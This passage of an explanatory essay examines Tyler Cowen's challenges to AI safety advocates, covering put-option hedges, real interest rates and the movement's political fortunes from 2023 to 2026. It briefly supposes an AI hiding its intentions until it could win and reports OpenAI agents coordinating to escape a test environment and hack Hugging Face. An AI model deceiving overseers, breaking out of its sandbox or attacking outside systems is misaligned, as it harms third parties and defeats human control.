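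This answers the first half of Chivers's objection, since a small premium takes little from the gains of a boom. It answers the second half only if a crisis comes before the end, while exchanges still work and there is time to use the money. Investors may well react early to bad news about AI. In February 2026, share prices dropped after an essay imagining mass white-collar unemployment by 2028 went viral, though the host of the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026) said only that the essay "allegedly" caused the fall. An AI that hid its intentions until it could win would give investors no such signal. Shares could also keep rising while life got worse for people, if AI systems ran the companies and traded with one another.

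Cowen argued that owning shares proves little about what worriers really believe, because people who are totally wrong about AI can still earn normal returns. "It is your shorts, whether explicit or implicit, that reveal your true soul," he wrote. He suggested that those who won't buy the puts may sense "deep down" that AI will have significant costs but won't be so bad after all.

That inference is weak. People leave many dangers unhedged, and someone replying online asked whether those who feared nuclear war were hypocrites for not rearranging their investments. Worriers can also act on their belief in other ways. *Do negative potential effects of AI imply shorting the market?* (2025), which reposts an essay from the blog Model Thinking, mentions spending more now or no longer saving for retirement. For someone who expects to die soon, either makes more sense than buying a put option.

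The journalist Matthew Yglesias offered a different defence that September. In Yglesias (2026), *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, he recalled that safety advocates had given him mostly bullish investment advice. He followed their advice to buy Nvidia, which paid off well, but not their advice to get a job at Anthropic and take some of the pay in stock, which would also have paid off. Some advocates even recommend call options on index funds, which pay if the market rises sharply. He described their thesis as the claim that AI will become transformative and that this brings a nontrivial chance of extinction. The extinction risk drives their policy proposals, but the prediction that AI will be transformative matters more to an investor. He therefore considers "it's all a bubble" the opposite of the safety view in financial terms.

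Yglesias expected that this would not satisfy Cowen, and conceded that it is "a little embarrassing" that the safety view is so hard to tell apart from optimism about AI. The profits on Nvidia show that some advocates were right about AI's commercial progress, but an optimist with no fear of AI would have made the same money.

### What the puts would have to pay

Hedging against AI disaster is expensive because most hedges cover short periods and the cost mounts over many years. One effective altruist took Cowen's advice and asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for help. Claude explained what was wrong with several of the ten answers. It then tried to hedge a 10% chance of very bad outcomes arriving 4 to 20 years later, and found nothing suitable among long-dated puts, volatility funds, gold and bitcoin. One fund that gains when investors expect larger price swings had lost 90% of its value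 in about five years. Even the Covid crash only brought it back to its level of three and a half years earlier, so a buyer who was right about a crash but much too early could still lose money.

A simple example shows how much the puts would need to return. Suppose someone spends $5,000 a year on one-year puts for ten years, or $50,000 in all. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance of a crash in which the puts pay while money is still useful. Ignoring interest and the premiums that an early crash would save, the buyer breaks even when:

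0.05 × payoff = $50,000, so the payoff must be $1,000,000.

Only the current year's puts can pay, so $5,000 of them must return 200 times their cost, or $1 million. Whether they can depends on their price. Suppose an index is at 100 and a put with a strike of 60 costs $0.50. The $5,000 buys 10,000 puts. If the index falls to 40, each put pays $20 and the buyer receives $200,000. Even if the index fell to zero, the buyer would receive only $600,000.

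A bet against the market can be worth making even if it loses money on average, because, like insurance, it can pay out when the buyer most needs money. The buyer might lose their job and most of their savings in a crash. But some disasters may come without warning. The table assumes a 5% chance of any AI disaster and shows how the required payoff changes.

| Value of a dollar in the crisis | Share of disasters with usable warning | Payoff needed to break even |
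|---|---|---|
| Same as now | All | $1,000,000 |
| Four times as much | All | $250,000 |
| Same as now | Half | $2,000,000 |
| Four times as much | Half | $500,000 |
| Any | None | No payoff is enough |

A person can therefore sincerely believe in a 5% risk and still consider the puts a bad purchase. Cowen's challenge is stronger against people who think disaster is likely, close and preceded by visible crises. If the payoff is $200,000 and a dollar is still worth what it is now, the puts break even at a 25% chance of a usable crash within the decade. That is below Alexander's 33% estimate for extinction, but his figure has no ten-year limit and includes disasters that come without warning.

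### Interest rates as evidence

In the 2024 post, Cowen also argued that market prices are a kind of referendum on predictions of doom, and that they "basically offer zero support" for those predictions. He thought this should embarrass a community that likes prediction markets, whether or not its members ought to short anything.

Fears of extinction are hard to detect in share prices, which depend both on what companies will earn and on how much investors value future money. Hopes of a boom can hide those fears. Some economists prefer to look at real interest rates (rates after inflation). In Marginal Revolution's *Do markets expect unaligned AGI risk?* (January 2023), Cowen shared an essay by three of his "favorite thinkers", who later developed it into a paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023).

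They start from the reasons people save. Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has less need to save today, and so does someone who expects to be dead. If many people save less, borrowers must offer higher rates. A simplified version of the standard formula is:

r ≈ ρ + p + γg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ measures impatience, p is the annual chance of extinction, g is the growth rate of consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value to people as they get richer. The prospect of an AI boom raises g and the prospect of AI doom raises p, so either one pushes r up. Yet 30- to 50-year real rates were low in 2023. The authors concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or investors were badly wrong, in which case at least $1 trillion was "lying on the table" in the US Treasury market.

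The formula also implies that a small risk would be hard to detect in interest rates. A 5% chance of extinction over ten years is about 0.5% a year, which would add half a percentage point to the real interest rate, and many other things move rates by that much. An 85% chance over the same period is about 17% a year, which would have an obvious effect. Basil Halperin, who co-wrote the paper, told the Mercatus Center in March 2026 that markets were not predicting growth of 30% a year any time soon, but that growth of 5% would be hard to read from rates.

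Rationalists objected that the bet might never pay off. They argued that a trader who foresees extinction profits only if other investors come to agree while there is still time to spend the money. Otherwise the trader does better to spend it now, on a holiday for example, and interest rates will move only when tens of millions of ordinary savers change their habits. As in the disagreement over puts, both sides' conclusions depend on whether a period of general alarm comes before extinction.

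Other critics doubt that a boom would raise interest rates at all. Nicholas Decker, whom Cowen's blog quoted in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), pointed out that people might save more if they expected much better goods to buy later. Caleb Maresca built a model in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the rate on safe assets falls to near zero, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026).

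Andrews and Farboodi's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2026) provides the most direct evidence, examining US government bond yields around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The declines were concentrated around releases that led forecasters to expect general AI sooner. In the simple model, this means investors came to expect slower growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome, either extinction or unlimited plenty.

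When Marginal Revolution posted an earlier version in September 2025, it answered the question in the paper's title with "No". The July 2026 version leans the other way. It reports that bonds with no direct link to AI react to new models, and suggests this may be because investors take transformative AI seriously. But the authors list several rival explanations and say their data cannot distinguish between them. The falling yields are not evidence that each new model made investors more afraid of extinction.

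Real rates rose during 2026, as the theory predicts for either an AI boom or an AI catastrophe. A more ordinary explanation is heavy borrowing to build data centres, which could raise rates even if nobody feared extinction. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, reported in August that real rates had reached their highest level in more than a decade across major economies as AI companies and governments sold more bonds. Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, found that most of the rise in US ten-year rates since late February was in real rates.

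### The share falls of late 2026

AI shares fell sharply in October and November 2026, and again on 4 December. Between 19 August, soon after Cowen renewed his challenge, and the close on 4 December, the S&P 500 index of large US companies fell 5.5%, from about 7,725 to 7,297. The technology-heavy Nasdaq 100 fell 9%, from about 29,506 to about 26,850. The August levels come from the market listings with Richmond's *30-Year Treasury Yield Hits Highest Level Since 2007* (2026). The December levels come from Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) for the S&P 500 and 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Closes Down 1.4% as Nasdaq Leads a Broad Tech Retreat* (2026) for the Nasdaq 100.

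These declines were too small to reach the strike prices of the kind of puts Cowen recommends. For a put bought in August with a strike price 30% below the S&P 500, the index would have had to fall below about 5,400.

The reasons for the falls matter more than their size. In November, Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing, returns on AI spending and political obstacles to data centres. On 4 December, The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026) pointed to a delayed filing by Nvidia, doubts about OpenAI's revenue targets and weak jobs data. That day, investors bought government bonds for safety and yields fell, but according to the interest-rate argument, fear of extinction should push yields up.

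Cowen himself does not think a crash in AI stocks would show that the technology had failed. In August 2026 he wrote in The Free Press that he did not dismiss the possibility of an AI bubble, but that Amazon, eBay and Google had kept growing after the dot-com crash. AI could likewise become more capable, and more dangerous, while its investors lose money. Worriers who bought the puts he suggests might therefore profit because AI had earned less than investors hoped, even if no catastrophe was approaching.

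## Whether the movement lost its influence after 2023

In May 2024, Cowen wrote in his Bloomberg column that people would remember it as the month the AI safety movement "died". This time he judged the movement by its political results.

### The May 2024 column

In the column, which also ran in The Irish Times as *To make artificial intelligence safer, use it more*, Cowen wrote that the movement probably peaked with the pause letter of March 2023. In that letter, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on existential risk, asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Many AI specialists signed, but no major laboratory stopped. Cowen had opposed the letter at the time, and he wrote in the column that it "got nowhere".

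He then listed what had happened since:

- **Politics.** Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and his working group had published a plan for federal AI policy. It offered a lot of support for research and stressed keeping America's lead. Cowen thought China's secrecy early in the Covid pandemic had persuaded lawmakers that they would rather face the risks of American AI.
- **Products.** OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all released major upgrades that spring.
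- **Markets.** Share prices were reaching new highs.
- **Academia.** Top scientists were not publishing models of the end of the world in *Science* or *Nature*. The economist Daron Acemoglu, who had signed the pause letter, had published a model in which AI raises world output only modestly.
- **Philosophy.** Nick Bostrom had written a more optimistic book, and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford had closed.

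The Schumer plan is the best of this evidence because it shows what lawmakers did after hearing from the movement. *The Past and Future of AI Safety*, a hostile account published by From the New World, says that legislators first relied on safety groups because "they were the only ones who showed up". From the autumn of 2023, Schumer's forums brought in more than 150 people, including academics, founders and venture capitalists. By this account, the movement lost influence in Washington because lawmakers were no longer hearing only from safety groups.

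The academic evidence is weaker. Acemoglu expects little growth because he doubts that AI will soon do much of the economy's work, but this isn't evidence about how dangerous an AI that could do that work would be. Cowen himself thought the forecast was too low. Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* is about what people would do with their lives if everything went well, and he could write about that without thinking it likely. Cowen said the reasons for the institute's closure were unknown, but in its own statement the institute blamed a long conflict with Oxford's philosophy faculty, which had frozen its hiring and fundraising in 2020.

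Cowen variously claimed that the movement had died, that it had peaked, and that its influence "may have waned". These are different claims, since a movement can remain powerful for decades after its peak, or recover after losing influence for a year or two. In his Marginal Revolution post *The death of the AI safety movement?*, he wrote that safety work would continue in many forms, but that "AI safetyism", as an intellectual movement, had peaked. The post also links to a version of the column set to the song "American Pie", so he probably did not mean literally that the movement had died.

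Even given what people knew in 2024, March 2023 is an odd date for the movement's peak. The pause letter published that month may have been its most famous moment, but officials acted on the movement's concerns later. In October, President Biden signed an executive order requiring developers to report on very large training runs. From the New World describes the order's reporting threshold as a mark of "doomer thought". In November, Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety.

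### Safety through use

Cowen did not think the movement's death was cause for panic. He returned to his example of the printing press, arguing that people could not have worked out its safety problems beforehand, so they dealt with them as they arose. He wanted companies to build safe AI in the same way, by releasing systems and improving them as people used them.

Advocates reply that this works only if people survive the mistakes. Peter Wildeford, an AI analyst and forecaster, has said that there are few chances to iterate when the stakes are very high. Mowshowitz agreed in *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*. He wrote that he trusts voluntary commitments and liability law as long as people can correct errors, but that at some point with AI they no longer can.

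An incident in 2026 partly supports both sides. Derek Thompson's *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (2026) recounts how OpenAI's agents coordinated to break out of a test environment and hack the website Hugging Face. They left tens of thousands of messages describing what they were doing, which researchers could study. As Cowen would expect, nobody could have learned this from an abstract argument. But the agents attacked an outside company during a test, so waiting until a product's release to find its faults would have been too late.

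### The OpenAI board crisis

Cowen's column mentions the "complicated board structures" meant to keep OpenAI and Anthropic safe, but not the crisis in which OpenAI's structure failed.

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with the directors. Four of the six directors voted to fire him: the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, the technology executive Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Understanding AI's *Firing Sam Altman hasn't worked out for OpenAI's board* describes Toner's and McCauley's connections to EA. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, an EA foundation that gave OpenAI at least $30 million in its early years. McCauley sat on the board of Effective Ventures, an EA charity.

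By Monday, more than 500 of OpenAI's roughly 700 employees had threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft. Sutskever signed their letter and said he deeply regretted his part in the firing. Altman was back within five days, and Toner and McCauley left the board.

Observers disagreed about why the four directors fired Sam Altman. In its article, Understanding AI assumed they believed they were protecting humanity from superhuman AI. The journalist Ezra Klein had also expected to find a disagreement over safety, but people on both sides told him there was none, and he "finally was convinced" that safety was not behind the dispute, as quoted in New Savanna's *The OpenAI Affair and the Nature of Business* (2023). A Wall Street Journal report fits neither account neatly. According to a comment on the LessWrong post *OpenAI: Facts from a Weekend*, the newspaper reported that about two days before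 the firing, executives had used a chat channel that Sutskever could read to discuss getting rid of the company's EA associations.

If Klein is right, the crisis was not a contest between safety and commerce, and Altman's return is weak evidence of how persuasive the movement's ideas were. His return does show that directors with full legal authority could not use that authority against their own staff. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* concluded that the non-profit "firewall" had given way to money.

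The news site Semafor blamed the movement's "strange detachment from practical expertise" and said its members did better on message boards than in boardrooms. Obsolete's *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?* questions this. Semafor's charge resembles Cowen's complaint about practical politics, but Cowen did not make the charge himself. That week he posted a statement by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, under the title "Solving for the Equilibrium", as New Savanna records. He often uses the phrase to ask how a situation will settle, without taking a side.

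In May 2024, Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together led OpenAI's work on controlling superhuman AI, resigned. Leike complained publicly that safety had come second to products. Cowen noted on Marginal Revolution that he had drafted his column before some of the recent controversies and that its argument did not depend on how one interpreted them.

### The Paris summit

Cowen's claim that the movement's influence had waned looked strongest nine months later, in February 2025, when France hosted the third AI summit in Paris and called it the AI Action Summit. The first summit, held by Britain at Bletchley Park in 2023, had produced a declaration acknowledging serious risks from advanced AI, which both China and the United States signed. At the second, in Seoul, companies made safety commitments.

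US Vice President JD Vance told the delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity instead of AI safety. "The AI future will not be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said. The organisers moved the International AI Safety Report, a 298-page review by about 100 experts, to a side event. The summit's declaration covered inclusion, sustainability and jobs but left out the risks that governments had acknowledged at Bletchley.

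The United States and Britain both refused to sign the declaration, but not simply because they opposed safety. A British spokesman said it did not do enough to address "harder questions around national security". Mowshowitz thought this was the right reason to refuse. He believed the American delegation had insisted on removing the safety content and then refused to sign because of the language about diversity.

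Mowshowitz considered the summit a real defeat. He wrote that governments had moved from coordinating on safety to coordinating against it, and that hopes of international agreement were "utterly collapsing". He thought the result vindicated people who had wanted to pass regulation while it was still politically possible. But he did not rule out future cooperation, and he expected crises to make politicians face the subject again.

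Wildeford was also disappointed, but argued in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit* that sweeping changes in consensus "rarely last". The consensus on AI had differed each year from 2022 to 2025, and he expected it to change again in 2026. He compared these shifts to Covid, when people first dismissed the threat and then predicted that society would change for ever. His argument also applies to Cowen's column, because Cowen inferred a lasting decline from about a year of setbacks.

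### Laws, testing institutes and company rules

Cowen wrote in 2024 that the biggest obstacles to AI development were the hundreds of bills in American state legislatures. He singled out one in California, evidently SB 1047, that he said would require pre-approval for advanced systems. From the New World calls Dan Hendrycks, who leads the Center for AI Safety, the driving force behind that bill. So when Cowen declared the movement dead, one of its leaders had a bill before the legislature of the state where most of the leading AI companies are based.

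California's legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed a narrower law, SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. New York enacted a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. Neither law comes close to a pause on AI development, but both address the movement's concern about catastrophe from the most advanced models.

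Cowen expected the rush of state bills to lead, as such rushes typically do, to a single federal approach that was "not too onerous". The Trump administration wanted something like that. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* recounts that Congress declined to pass a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and that President Trump then tried to impose the ban by executive order in December 2025. By March 2026 Trump was accepting some regulation, with gestures towards child safety and communities facing higher electricity prices.

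People who fear extinction had little to do with that change. Parents worried about chatbots and households worried about their electricity bills came to those concerns without reading Bostrom. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026) describes many competing voices, and the people pictured with it include the former Google researcher Timnit Gebru and the populist Steve Bannon. Counting every new AI rule as a success for the movement would greatly exaggerate its influence.

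The government testing institutes have a clearer link to the movement. Several countries, including Britain, the United States and Japan, set them up around the time of the first two summits to evaluate advanced models. In 2025 Britain and the United States dropped "safety" from their institutes' names, which became the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but both governments kept the testers. China, France and India also created similar bodies, though Wildeford noted that the French and Indian ones were mostly joint programmes of existing organisations with no new resources.

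Inside the companies, the movement's main legacy from the summits is the safety framework, a document where a company says what dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. By February 2025, according to Wildeford, voluntary commitments covered every top company investing billions in AI. The French company Mistral had promised a framework in Seoul but had not produced one.

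The frameworks varied a good deal in quality. Mowshowitz was pleasantly surprised by Microsoft's, which requires tests throughout training and provides for stopping development if the risks are bad enough. But he saw nothing that would stop Microsoft's managers from getting around it in practice. He thought Meta showed disdain for the exercise in its framework. The frameworks are evidence against the claim that the movement died, since companies were still adopting its methods afterward. They are weaker evidence that the movement had power, because a company can rewrite its own promises.

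### The return of the issue in 2026

The consensus changed again in 2026, as Wildeford had predicted. In August the Republican White House was planning to vet the most advanced models before their wide release. Cowen had cited a similar measure, pre-approval, in 2024 as an example of what obstructive states might do. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, described an industry that seemed "sort of paused" at the frontier, though no company had formally agreed to slow down. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed a standards body to test frontier models, and other AI leaders had endorsed the idea.

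In September, Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and warned publicly that AI was getting out of control. Derek Thompson reports that dozens of politicians in the United States and abroad called for new safety rules. Coxon told the television presenter Anderson Cooper that humanity might not be here in five years. Marcus (2026) rejected that prediction in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* and argued that the constant focus on such scenarios had made AI's real harms worse.

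Days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on the industry to "pace the frontier", meaning to coordinate on slowing AI progress. He also wanted outside evaluators to have the same kind of access as employees. Altman agreed on both points, though Reece (2026) remarked in *Pacing the frontier* that the two men "don't agree on very much". The heads of two leading laboratories now accepted that AI might need to slow down, whereas the pause letter three years earlier had not stopped any major laboratory.

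How much the movement caused this depends partly on whether the executives mean what they say. Legum's *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* (2026) called Amodei's proposals "relatively toothless" and saw no real sign that Anthropic was restraining its own development. Ben Thompson's *Frontier Overhangs* (2026) allowed that the call might be sincere but pointed out that extra time would also suit the leading laboratories' business strategy. Alexander replied to such suspicions that the companies' leaders had given the same warnings before they had companies, and in many cases before they worked in the industry. This is good evidence that their beliefs are sincere and come from the movement's ideas, but it cannot show that they will give up a commercial lead for those beliefs.

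Critics of the movement's influence now tend to assume it has a lot. In Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026), Matthew Petti argues that fear of superintelligence is driving decisions that make AI less transparent and concentrate it in fewer hands. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) complains that EA has grown too close to the AI companies and calls for humanists to take the lead. But Johnston reports that the campaign against safety advocates has won over several politicians and even the White House, so the movement's access to government remains insecure.

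Amodei's idea of pacing is much weaker than a pause. In a second essay at the end of November, he called stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists Amodei's proposed principles for legislation, including auditing, evaluators inside the companies and a speed limit to stop AI systems from taking over the work of improving AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomed the essay as a step in the right direction but thought it fell well short. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead, so he wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown with China.

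The movement has had more success in getting powerful people to share its worries than in getting them to do what it asks. Mowshowitz made a similar judgement in August on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, in *Pick Your Poison*, when he called the situation both a total victory and a total defeat for LessWrong. The victory may also be partly due to the behaviour of AI systems. Politicians who had ignored arguments about hypothetical systems had more reason to listen once real ones were breaking into other companies' computers.

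A commenter on *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, an essay posted on LessWrong, objected to its talk of a single doomer movement. The objection bears on all these verdicts, including Cowen's column, because the factions have fared very differently. People who want outside testing have gained laws, institutes and allies among chief executives since 2024. Those who want to stop AI have gained publicity, but the laboratories are still building it.

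Cowen still opposed government efforts to slow AI in his March 2026 column for The Free Press. In August, more than two years after declaring the movement dead, he was still arguing with its members.
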